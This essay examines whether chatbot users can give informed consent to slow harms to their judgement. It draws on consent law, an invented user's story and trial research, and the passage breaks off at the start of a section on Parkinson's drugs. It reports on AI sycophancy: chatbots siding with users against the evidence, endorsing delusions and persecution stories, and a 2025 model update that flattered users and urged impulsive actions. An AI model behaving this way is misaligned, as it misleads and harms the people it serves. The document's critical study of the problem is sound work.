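# Informed consent for cumulative psychological effects users cannot foresee

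## What informed consent requires and why slow harm to judgement defeats it

A person gives informed consent when they agree freely, are capable of deciding, and know and understand what matters to the decision. The idea comes from medicine and medical research, where, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, it displaced an older ethos of trusting the doctor to decide. Lawyers and regulators now ask how much of it should apply to consumer products that may change how people think and feel, including AI chatbots. The hard cases involve a cumulative effect, a change that is not noticeable after any single use but builds up over many. A change that weakens judgement may also weaken insight, a person's awareness that their own thinking, mood or behaviour has changed.

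Ines, an invented user, installs a companion chatbot on 1 January. Companion chatbots are programs that people use for an ongoing social or emotional relationship. She ticks the box to accept its terms, which mention that the chatbot can make mistakes and does not replace professional care. She is well and curious, and nobody is pressuring her. She talks to it about five times a day, and it mostly agrees with her, especially about the faults of her sister and her manager. By September she has stopped speaking to her sister, has left her job, sleeps four hours a night and believes she is unusually good at seeing through other people. No single conversation would have seemed to her like the point where things went wrong, and she would accept the terms again without hesitation.

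We do not know how often anything like this happens, and many people enjoy these products without coming to harm. But suppose it did happen to Ines, and the chatbot was a cause. Did she consent to it?

### The elements of consent

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, list the five elements usually used to analyse informed consent, which are disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and the act of consent. They do not accept the list as a definition, because a physician who needs an operation can give well-informed consent without any disclosure if she already knows the relevant information. On their account, informed consent in the full sense is an autonomous authorisation. The person substantially understands the proposal, is substantially free of other people's control, and intentionally gives someone else permission to go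 ahead.

Faden and Beauchamp contrast this with effective consent, which is whatever satisfies an institution's rules. Either can exist without the other. In one of their examples, a nineteen-year-old agrees, after long thought, to give a kidney to her injured twin in a state where the age of consent to surgery is twenty-one. Her authorisation is autonomous but has no legal effect. They also cite a North Carolina statute that treated a signed form as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient did not. By ticking the box, Ines gave effective consent at most.

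Their treatment of competence matters more for Ines's case. Competence is the ability to perform a particular task, and a person can have it at one time and lack it at another. Someone with manic depression may be unfit to decide about treatment during an acute manic phase and fit at other times. Competence also comes in degrees, so the law has to set a cut-off. In September, Ines might manage her bank account well and still be a poor judge of whether the chatbot is harming her.

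Faden and Beauchamp confine "informed consent" to medicine and research, because that is what the term has meant in every significant document on the subject. On their account, people who sign leases and contracts give some other kind of agreement, which is an objection to using the term for chatbots at all. A chatbot company could fairly add that Ines was a customer, not a patient or research subject. This seems right about how the term has been used, but it is less clear that the reasons for requiring informed consent apply only in medicine and research. Of the justifications that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews, those based on the special status of the body fit a chatbot badly, but protecting people from harm, and from the arbitrary power of those who know much more than they do, fits rather better.

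### The legal test of disclosure

*Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, is the leading American case on what a doctor has to tell a patient. Jerry Canterbury was nineteen and had pain between his shoulder blades. His surgeon recommended a laminectomy, which removes the rear arch of a vertebra, but did not mention that about one per cent of such operations lead to paralysis. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, the surgeon said it was no more serious than any other. The day after the operation, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. The surgeon testified that telling patients about the risk was bad medicine because it might scare them away from surgery they needed.

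The trial judge had thrown out the claims, and the appeals court ordered a new trial. It refused to use the profession's customs as the standard for what doctors must tell patients. It held that a risk is material when a reasonable patient in the same situation would probably give weight to it, alone or as part of a "cluster of risks", in choosing whether to go ahead. The court limited this test in two ways. Courts must judge doctors on foresight, meaning what they knew or should have known that the patient needed to hear. Patients must also show causation, by an objective test of whether a prudent person in their position would have refused if properly informed. The court distrusted patients' own testimony on this point because, after an injury, their answer is a guess influenced by the injury.

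The UK Supreme Court reached a similar position in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery has diabetes, and diabetic women are more likely to have large babies. She faced a 9–10 per cent risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders stick during delivery. Her obstetrician did not tell her, because the chance of grave injury to the baby was far smaller (about 1 in 500 for damage to the nerves of the arm) and she believed that most women who heard of the risk would ask for a caesarean, against their own interests. Complications in the delivery left Montgomery's son with serious disabilities. The court found for Montgomery. It adopted the reasonable-patient test and held that a risk is also material if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would care about it.

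Three of the court's remarks bear on Ines. Materiality "cannot be reduced to percentages", because it also depends on the nature of the harm, the value of the benefits to the patient and the alternatives. A doctor does not fulfil the duty by bombarding a patient with technical detail or routinely demanding a signature. It is also unrealistic to rely on patients to ask questions when they may not know there is anything to ask, and patients who know little are the ones who most need the information. A box of terms on a sign-up screen does poorly on all three points. The second route to materiality could also require more disclosure from a chatbot company than from an obstetrician, since a company that stores months of someone's conversations may have a good deal of evidence about what that person would want to know.

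Both courts, however, were discussing doctors. The D.C. Circuit based the duty partly on a trust that goes beyond arm's-length dealing, and a software company will say that it deals with its users at arm's length. For companies, the closest existing obligation is in product liability law.

### The duty to warn

A maker's legal duty to warn requires it to tell users about dangers that it knows or should know of and that they would not recognise. This is less than consent requires, because nobody has to check that the user understood or agreed. The legal scholar Jay Katz, whom Faden and Beauchamp discuss, complained that what American courts called informed consent gave patients little more than such a warning.

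Under the model jury instruction for failure-to-warn claims, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), the plaintiff must prove that the product had potential risks that the maker knew of, or could have known of from generally accepted science, when it supplied the product. The plaintiff must also prove that the risks posed a substantial danger in foreseeable use, that ordinary consumers would not have recognised them, that the maker failed to warn adequately, and that this failure was a substantial factor in the harm. Under the companion instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1222. Negligence* (2003), the jury judges the maker's conduct by whether a reasonable maker in the same position would have warned. The jury in K.G.M.'s lawsuit, the first over social media addiction to reach a verdict, answered questions that broadly followed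 this pattern.

New Mexico's instruction, NMOneSource's *Duty of the supplier; warning*, states the limits more plainly. A supplier need not warn of a risk it didn't know about, unless ordinary care would have revealed it, or of a risk it can reasonably expect to be obvious to users. Both limits leave room for argument about chatbots. It is obvious that hours of chatting use up an evening, but much less obvious that they might alter how a person weighs evidence about their own sister.

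The law can also impose a continuing duty to warn of dangers the maker learns about after supplying the product. For prescription drugs, the Judicial Council of California describes this as a duty to warn physicians for as long as the product is in use. The warning goes to physicians because a US drug maker may usually warn the prescribing doctor instead of the patient. For products in general, the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US case law, supports a duty to warn after sale where a reasonable seller would do so. The relevant factors include whether the seller can identify the users and get a warning to them. This can be hard for a lawnmower maker, but a chatbot company has an account for Ines and can show her a warning when she uses the chatbot, which she does five times a day.

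The fit becomes awkward on causation, where Ines has to show that a warning would have made a difference. Courts in some US states help plaintiffs by presuming that the user would have read and followed an adequate warning, which leaves the maker to prove otherwise. This "heeding presumption" grew out of a comment in the older Restatement (Second) of Torts that lets a seller who gives a warning assume people will heed it. Courts reasoned that if sellers may assume warnings work, a seller who gave none cannot simply assert that a warning would have failed.

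The presumption is a tolerable fiction for a warning on 1 January, when Ines was well and could have acted on it, though people skip such notices and discount distant risks. For a warning in September, it depends on the same judgement that, on her own case, the product had weakened. The more convincingly her lawyers prove that her judgement had gone, the stronger the company's reply that she would have dismissed any message on the screen. But if no warning could have worked, a court may well ask why the company relied on warnings instead of changing the product.

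The presumption therefore makes sense for her only if it applies to a warning that comes early enough for her to use. But an early warning has to describe a danger that looks tiny when it is given.

### A small risk taken 1,825 times

The following numbers are invented, and nobody has measured their real counterparts. Suppose that each session with a chatbot carries a 1 in 20,000 chance of starting a lasting psychological problem. Call that chance *p*. The chance that one session passes without starting the problem is 1 − *p*, the chance that *n* sessions in a row all do so is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and so the chance that the problem has started by the end of *n* sessions is

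1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Five sessions a day come to 1,825 in a year. With *p* = 0.00005, the formula gives a yearly risk of about 8.7 per cent. Suppose the product wears down the user's resistance, so that the chance of harm per session doubles after session 600 and doubles again after session 1,200. The chance of a year without harm is then (1 − *p*)^600 × (1 − 2*p*)^600 × (1 − 4*p*)^625, and the total risk is about 19 per cent.

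| Sessions so far | Risk so far, constant chance | Risk so far, doubling chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| 600 (end of April) | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,200 (late August) | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| 1,825 (end of December) | 8.7% | 19.3% |

A notice that put the risk at 1 in 20,000 per conversation would be true but misleading. That figure is a two-hundredth of the risk that the surgeon in Canterbury thought too slight to mention, while the figure for a year is close to the risk that the UK Supreme Court called substantial in Montgomery. Which figure is material depends on what the user is deciding, and hardly anyone decides about a single conversation; Ines, for example, was taking up a habit. A court could use the D.C. Circuit's phrase "cluster of risks" to consider the habit as a whole, although the judges were referring to the several hazards of one operation.

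In the doubling case, the warning is also badly timed. More than half of the year's risk falls in the last 625 sessions, after the user's resistance has dropped twice. By then, the warning on the sign-up screen is eight months old.

The model is too simple because it assumes that a single session causes the harm. A strictly cumulative effect builds up gradually, so no session has its own probability of causing it, and a statement of the risk is informative only if it describes months of use. That statement would also have to cover the benefits of months of use. Someone who finds the chatbot a comfort every day also gets 1,825 small benefits over five years, and under Montgomery the importance of those benefits to the person is one factor in whether a risk is material.

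### Three failures of foresight

It makes a difference why Ines did not see September coming.

Suppose the company knew because its researchers had noticed the pattern in heavy users, while she had no way to notice it herself. Then her consent lacked disclosure, and therefore understanding, since she could not understand what nobody told her. Courts developed both the medical rule and the duty to warn for this situation. A clear statement at the start, describing the effects over months rather than minutes, would do much to correct the problem.

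Perhaps nobody knew about the harm, because the product was new and no one had followed its users for long enough. In that case the company has withheld nothing, so the disclosure requirement is met, but neither the user nor anyone else understands the risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bioethicists generally hold that consent can still be informed when the ignorance comes purely from the early stage of research. Otherwise no one could ever test a new drug. Product law likewise excuses a maker that could not have known. The company can still tell users that no one has yet studied a year of daily use. It is also held to what it should have known, so it cannot plead ignorance on a question that ordinary care would have led it to investigate. Once the harm is known, any continuing duty to warn applies to the people already using the product.

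The remaining possibility, which can arise with or without the other two, is that the effect may damage the capacity Ines would need to withdraw her consent. If the company had told her everything on 1 January, including the 19 per cent, and she had understood it and freely accepted, every element of informed consent would have been in place that day. By September, her capacity would be failing on the one question that counts. Her understanding would be failing too, because she would read a new warning as a description of other people. Voluntariness would also be in doubt if the chatbot's steady agreement had become a kind of control over what she believes, though flattery alone would not be enough to show that.

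Consent to something that goes on for months has to last beyond the start, so it depends partly on the person being able to stop. This is why research participants keep the right to withdraw at any point. In September Ines can still delete her account, but she has lost much of her ability to see a reason to. More disclosure does not fix this, because she would have to use the same weakened judgement to assess what she was told. If anything does, it will be something she arranged in advance, another person, or a change in the product.

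### Choices that change the chooser

Some philosophers doubt that even the well-informed Ines of 1 January could have made a properly informed choice. The argument comes from the Yale philosopher L. A. Paul, whose *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019) introduces it with an offer from Dracula to make you a vampire. You cannot know what being a vampire is like until you are one, and becoming one will permanently change what you care about. Paul calls an experience transformative when it both teaches a person something they could not learn any other way and changes their core preferences. Her main real example is having a first child.

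This is a problem for decision theory. People ordinarily choose by imagining each outcome, estimating how good and how likely it is, and comparing the results. If the value of an outcome lies largely in what it is like to live it, and you cannot know that in advance, you cannot estimate how good it would be. The change in preferences adds a further problem, because it is unclear whether the preferences you have before the change or those you have after it should count. Asking people who have gone through it helps less than one would hope. The vampires all recommend becoming a vampire, but the bite may have distorted their desires.

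This last point could easily be misused to dismiss every satisfied chatbot user. Parents also recommend parenthood after it has changed them, and few of us conclude that they have lost their judgement. A change in values is not by itself damage, and Ines may simply have become someone who sees less of her sister. Showing that she has been harmed requires evidence that does not depend on whether she or anyone else approves of the result, such as her lost sleep or plainly false beliefs about her manager.

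Most replies to Paul hold that people can consent to a kind of uncertainty they recognise. *Expecting the Unexpected* argues that new experiences usually resemble old ones enough for people to know partly what they will be like, which is often enough to make a rational estimate. A post on the BMJ's medical ethics blog objects that if transformation undermined autonomy, consent would be impossible for migration, religious conversion, chemotherapy and nearly every other major life decision.

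Villiger (2024), in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, develops the reply for psychedelic-assisted therapy, which can shift a patient's values in one session. Villiger grants that patients cannot imagine the experience, but argues that they know they want to escape their illness and can rely on evidence instead. That evidence has to show roughly how likely the treatment is to help or make things worse, and by how much in each case. Villiger cites a pooled response rate of 57 per cent, and negative symptoms after the session in 0.9 per cent of 250 participants at Johns Hopkins. These figures are preliminary and come from small, closely supervised trials.

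I find no comparable set of numbers that Ines could have consulted, and she was not trying to escape an illness.

 

Villiger's doubts about using the therapy to help people stop smoking also support this point, since the case for accepting an unknown change is weaker when a person's present state is not very bad. A lonely or distressed user might come closer to meeting the condition, provided someone had gathered the evidence.

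Gradual change should be easier to consent to than sudden change, because people can reconsider along the way. Carel and Kidd (2019), in *Expanding Transformative Experience*, point out that many transformations happen gradually, and Villiger treats this as a safeguard. In a new relationship or a course of psychotherapy, people can reconsider their consent after each step and stop if they dislike where things are going. That seems right for most slow changes, and it may be right for most people who use chatbots. But it assumes that the person who reconsiders at step 1,200 can judge about as well as the person who agreed at step one. If the change itself erodes that ability, going slowly no longer protects people, because the earlier steps have altered the judgement they use to assess the next one, and each step looks acceptable.

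## What is known about chatbots' effects over weeks and months, and whether users notice

A company that wanted to warn Ines would need to know how months of chatting affect people, how often those effects occur, and whether the people affected can tell. The main trials so far have lasted three to six weeks, and researchers know more about the effects of one conversation than about those of regular use.

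### A month of ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for at least five minutes a day (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. They used questionnaires to measure loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (distress at being without it, or a feeling of needing it) and problematic use (compulsive use that harms other parts of a person's life).

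The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that people who spoke with the chatbot ended up a little less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, though this advantage shrank with longer use. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effect of any condition the researchers assigned.

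The remaining finding is a correlation in which people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever group they were in. In the first version, each extra unit of daily use was associated with a rise of 0.03 in loneliness (on a scale from 1 to 4), a fall of 0.05 in socialising (0 to 5), and rises of 0.10 in dependence (1 to 5) and 0.04 in problematic use.

Random assignment makes groups alike on average, so a later difference between them probably comes from whatever the researchers assigned. In this trial, they assigned voices and topics but let participants choose how long to use the chatbot. Two participants might both start with a loneliness score of 2.2, about the trial's average. One goes through a break-up in the second week, talks to the chatbot for twenty minutes a night and finishes at 2.8. The other has an ordinary month, talks for five minutes a day and finishes at 2.2.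 The analysis adjusts for starting scores, but theirs were the same, so the break-up's effect looks like an effect of the extra minutes. The extra minutes may also have increased loneliness, but the trial can't separate the two effects.

The study by Fang and colleagues also had no group that went without a chatbot. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across all participants, and the researchers point out that holidays or the season might explain both changes. The study therefore doesn't justify companies in citing the fall in loneliness as a benefit, or critics in citing the heavy-use result as proof of harm.

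Even the heaviest user in this trial averaged under 28 minutes a day, and the average across all participants was 5.3 minutes. The trial therefore included nobody who talks to a companion for three hours a night. Many participants also dropped out: *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,539 people joined and 981 finished. If those who were getting worse tended to leave, the results would miss them.

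In a study of ordinary use by the same collaboration, Phang and colleagues tracked about 6,000 of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months. Software checked each conversation for emotional cues, such as seeking support or expressing affection, and the researchers fitted a straight line to each person's daily rate of these cues. Among people with at least 14 days of use, the trend was flat or downward for most and upward for a small group. The study followed individuals for longer than the trial did, so it comes closer to observing a cumulative effect. It suggests that most heavy users do not grow steadily more emotional with the chatbot, but the researchers knew too little about the small group to say whether the chatbot or events in people's lives explained the rise.

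They also found that a small number of people had a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. We could learn very little about those people from an average over all users, even a reassuring one.

### Trials with a comparison group

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) fills some of these gaps. Researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They asked another 1,506 people from the same pool to talk to it once and come back a month later. Nearly nine in ten people in each group completed the study.

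The researchers also controlled how friendly the chatbot was with a steering vector, a pattern added to a language model's internal activity to push its answers in a chosen direction. They added or subtracted different amounts of this pattern to make five versions of one model, from cold and formal to openly interested in a relationship. Each participant was given one version at random, so differences between the groups are evidence of the effects of the chatbot's friendliness.

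At first, people found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment grew instead. People's sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher with the friendlier versions, and it rose by about 2 points a week in every group, slightly faster in the friendlier ones. Most of that rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. They also felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between "liking" and "wanting", which psychologists also see in addiction and, in milder forms, in phone use. Four weeks of chatting brought no discernible benefit to people's psychological or social health.

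The researchers acknowledge that an ordinary friendship also loses its novelty while attachment grows. They think the chatbot differs because the sense of being understood fell too. A person's continued use of a product is weak evidence that they still think well of it, and I would put more weight on this than on the comparison with addiction.

Other results are less worrying. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. People who wanted social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those people reported larger effects on their dealings with others.

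A trial of this size can rule out a large effect on the average person, but not a rare one. Suppose about 91 people had the companion, and that three weeks of use seriously harms one user in 1,000. The chance that the trial includes at least one such case is 1 − 0.999^91, or about 9 per cent. With the 2,028 people in the UK trial, the chance is 87 per cent, but the researchers would expect only about two cases, too few to distinguish from the breakdowns that happen anyway.

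In September 2026, *Living with AI Companions* reported that sustained AI companionship predicts lower wellbeing, and that reduced interaction with other people accounts for the link. The direction of cause is unclear, since people who have begun to see less of their friends may turn to a companion for that reason.

Trials of chatbots designed to support mental health have tended to find small to moderate reductions in distress among young people. Some of these trials use a design that would also help in studies of other chatbots. In a six-week trial of a wellbeing app called Flourish, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) compares everyone assigned to the app with the control group, however much each person used it. The comparison therefore isn't distorted if someone uses the app more because of a bad month. But results from a purpose-built app used a few times a week are weak evidence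 about the effects of an open-ended companion, and vice versa.

### How a chatbot could weaken judgement

Most of these trials measured mood and attachment, but the concern about consent is that a chatbot might change how well people judge their own situation. The best-studied way this could happen is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

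Training helps to explain why chatbots tend to agree with users. Developers have often collected people's ratings of answers, trained a second model to predict those ratings, and adjusted the chatbot until the second model scored it highly. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, this process makes the chatbot more likely to agree. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method captures what people prefer in the short term, which may differ from what serves them later.

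Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using posts where the community had decided that the poster had. The models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time.

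The team then tested the effect on 800 people, who each recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those who got endorsement rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Two further experiments, with 1,605 people who read a reply about an imagined conflict, found larger effects. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply and 50 per cent after a flattering one.

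These experiments show that flattery from a chatbot can shift a person's judgement of a quarrel, at least for a few minutes. Each was a single session, so they do not show that the shift lasts or accumulates. They also had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from disapproval making people less sure of themselves. Being less willing to apologise is not always a mistake, although the researchers chose imagined conflicts where most people thought the user was wrong.

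Flattery can have a cumulative effect only if people keep coming back for it, and there is some evidence that they rely on chatbots more over time. In the UK trial, participants assigned to emotional topics relied on the chatbot more than those who discussed politics. They had a stronger wish to talk problems over with it between sessions, and they acted on its advice more. The gap in reliance grew from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth.

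Withdrawal from other people would then remove a check on the chatbot's influence. Friends and relatives disagree with us, sometimes unfairly, and they notice when we seem unlike ourselves. Users who see less of them hear fewer opinions besides the chatbot's and have fewer people who could tell them if they had changed. In Ines's case, the sister she stopped speaking to may have been the person most likely to notice any change in her.

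In the most serious cases, a user and a chatbot may reinforce each other's false beliefs. If a user suggests that colleagues are watching her and the chatbot treats this as plausible, she now has what looks like a second opinion. Because the chatbot composes each answer from the conversation so far, its agreement also becomes part of the basis for its next answer. She can then state the idea more firmly, which gives the chatbot more to agree with. A memory that carries over between conversations could extend this loop for months. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which the chatbot endorsed elaborate stories of persecution or grand spiritual identities, with words such as "CONFIRMED". Safeguards can also become less reliable as conversations lengthen. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes work on this problem, and the company later reported over 95 per cent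 reliability on a set of difficult long conversations.

There is evidence, of varying strength, for several steps in a sequence from flattery to reliance to isolation to worse judgement. Nobody has followed the same people through the whole sequence, and most who take the first step may never take the others.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even a user who had read everything above before signing up would have consented to a product that its maker could change overnight. OpenAI did so on 24 and 25 April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

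OpenAI's update combined several adjustments that had each seemed beneficial. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes the combination weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the release, a small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update based on the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

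In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. In a copy on its community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with the chatbot develop over time. OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions late on 27 April. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

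No user could have foreseen this from the terms of service, since the company's own tests had missed it. The episode is weaker as evidence of harm, because it lasted only a few days and OpenAI did not report how many people acted on bad advice or what happened to them. It also ended partly because people complained. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) says the reversal followed widespread reports of excessive flattery, including support for delusions and destructive ideas.

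### Whether users notice

The complaints show that some users can recognise sycophancy. But the small group who tried the update before release had apparently liked the same behaviour. Which reaction is typical matters a great deal for consent, because a person who notices a change can stop, complain or ask someone else for advice.

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether chatbot users notice changes in their own judgement. Such a test would follow users for months, measure their judgement at intervals, and ask them whether they had changed. It would then compare their answers with the measurements and with what a friend or relative had observed. The existing evidence is indirect, and most of it concerns how people rate a chatbot while it may be influencing them.

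In the most informative experiments, by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality than disapproving ones. They trusted the flattering chatbot 6 to 9 per cent more, depending on the kind of trust, and were about 13 per cent more willing to use it again for similar questions. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view.

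A high rating doesn't by itself prove that users are unaware of being flattered. Someone who has just had a row with a friend may want comfort, know that the chatbot is taking their side, and rate it highly for that reason. Companies can also reasonably say that customers are good judges of what they like. It is harder to explain in this way why users call the replies objective, because people don't usually describe a reply as objective if they believe it is flattering them. In one of the experiments, participants who saw the adviser as more objective also moved further towards thinking they were right.

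In the same experiment, the researchers gave 801 people replies written by an AI, telling some that the writer was a person and others that it was an AI. Those who thought they were reading an AI's reply trusted it less and rated its quality lower, but they were just as susceptible to flattery. General distrust of the source did not protect them, which is a bad sign for notices like the one Ines accepted, which said that the chatbot can make mistakes. The result does not settle whether a more specific notice, such as "this chatbot tends to take your side", would do better, and Cheng and colleagues suggest trying such warnings.

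The largest relevant study outside the laboratory comes mainly from researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbot. Sharma and colleagues used software to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations, without reading them, for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead a person to believe something false about the world, adopt value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their own values. The most common severe type was the potential to distort a person's view of reality, which occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some users asked for complete romantic messages, seemed to send them word for word, and came back for the next.

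The researchers also looked at conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down at the time. Those with moderate or severe potential to undermine users' autonomy got thumbs up more often than the average conversation.

Some users who sent messages that the chatbot had drafted later came back and expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The study also found users who adopted conspiracy theories that the chatbot had validated and then acted on them in the real world. The first kind of mistake may be easier to notice, though this is speculation, because a message usually gets a reply, and a cold or puzzled reply is evidence that something went wrong. Someone who acquires a false belief may receive no such correction, particularly if the belief explains away anyone who disagrees.

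For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues analysed single conversations, so they could not track how a person changed over months. They argue that small distortions compound, but they did not measure this. Their definition covers what people end up believing and doing, but not whether people's capacity to judge has declined. Most of the results concern potential harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a user did afterwards. Only some users rate their conversations, and the researchers allow that the ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer to someone else, which is not always unhealthy.

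Some evidence suggests that users do notice changes. In the UK trial, people's ratings of the friendlier chatbots fell as their enjoyment declined. But enjoyment is about the easiest thing to observe in oneself. The April update was also easier to notice than a slow change would be, because ChatGPT's behaviour changed within two days and people could compare it with the previous week's and compare notes with each other. Someone whose opinion of her manager has hardened a little each week since January can't make either comparison.

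If users do lose insight, that would also affect how to interpret the trials, because nearly all of them rely on questionnaires. Questionnaires are a reasonable way to measure loneliness, which is largely a matter of feeling lonely, but they are much less suited to measuring judgement, because a person who has come to hold a false belief will report it as true. A trial that finds no change in what people say about themselves is therefore more reassuring about their mood than about their judgement.

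### Company figures on users in distress

Companies can observe more users than any trial can include. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated what share of users show signs of serious distress or attachment in a given week. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* converted the percentages into numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had claimed that month.

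| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, out of 800 million a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

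One person can show more than one sign, so the rows cannot be added to get a total number of people. The numbers are large enough to matter whatever their cause, but they do not measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed.

People had psychosis and suicidal thoughts long before chatbots existed, so finding signs of them in ChatGPT conversations does not show that the product caused them. To show that, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who do not use ChatGPT, or with themselves before they began. A low rate among users would not show that ChatGPT is harmless either. If users were healthier than the general population to start with, ChatGPT could harm some of them without raising their rate above that of the general population.

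Detection is also difficult. OpenAI compares it to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease and the test wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000, it will flag about ten healthy people for every sick one. The company says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. Clinicians who assessed the chatbot's answers for OpenAI agreed with each other 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether an answer was desirable.

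The figures also cover only a single week. A steady 0.07 per cent could mean that the same people are unwell all year or that a new group becomes unwell every week. The difference would matter a lot to someone deciding whether to use a chatbot regularly. OpenAI could find out which is happening by following accounts over time, as it did for the voice users.

In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that an updated model gave 65 to 80 per cent fewer answers that fell short of the company's standards in these areas. This figure measures how the chatbot responds to people in distress, so it doesn't show whether fewer people became distressed. OpenAI says it did not design ChatGPT to replace or mimic human relationships, but that people may choose to use it that way.

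### What a company could truthfully tell users

A chatbot company could state some risks as known. A single conversation with a flattering chatbot can make people more certain they are right and less willing to make amends, and people tend to prefer flattering answers. Warmer chatbots make people feel more attached over four weeks. The company may also change the chatbot's behavior, and its tests may miss a change for the worse. The measured effects are mostly modest, and nobody has established how long they last, so a notice that called them damage to the mind would overstate the evidence.

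Other risks are suspected. Heavy use may increase loneliness and dependence, or lonely and dependent people may use chatbots heavily, and quite possibly both are true. A chatbot may deepen a delusion in someone who is already becoming ill, and perhaps start one in someone who is not. Transcripts make it plausible that chatbots deepen delusions, but provide little evidence about whether they start them. Repeated flattery may also gradually weaken a person's judgement, making them worse at noticing the flattery. This fits the experiments, but none has lasted long enough to test it. A notice could accurately state that these things may happen and that researchers disagree about how often.

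Nobody knows the chance of lasting harm after a year of daily use, either for users in general or for those who are young, isolated or already unwell. This is the figure that would matter most to someone in Ines's position. It is also unknown whether the effects fade when people stop, and what proportion of those affected would recognise the change in themselves. The experiments mostly tested models from 2024 and 2025, which companies have since replaced with more capable ones whose effects may be better or worse. A company can truthfully say on a sign-up screen that these things are unknown, but that may not stay true for many years, because companies already hold the conversation records that researchers would need to find out.

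## Parkinson's drugs that cause compulsive gambling

Dopamine agonists can slowly change what people want without their noticing. These drugs imitate dopamine, one of the chemicals nerve cells use to signal to each other. Doctors prescribe them for Parkinson's disease and for restless legs syndrome, an irresistible urge to move that often ruins sleep. The best known are pramipexole (brand name Mirapex) and ropinirole (Requip). In some patients they cause compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour, which doctors call impulse control disorders. These often begin a year or more after the first pill. People still dispute whether chatbots cause slow harm, but researchers have established that these drugs do, so the case can show how well warnings work when the harm is known.

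### How a movement drug affects desire

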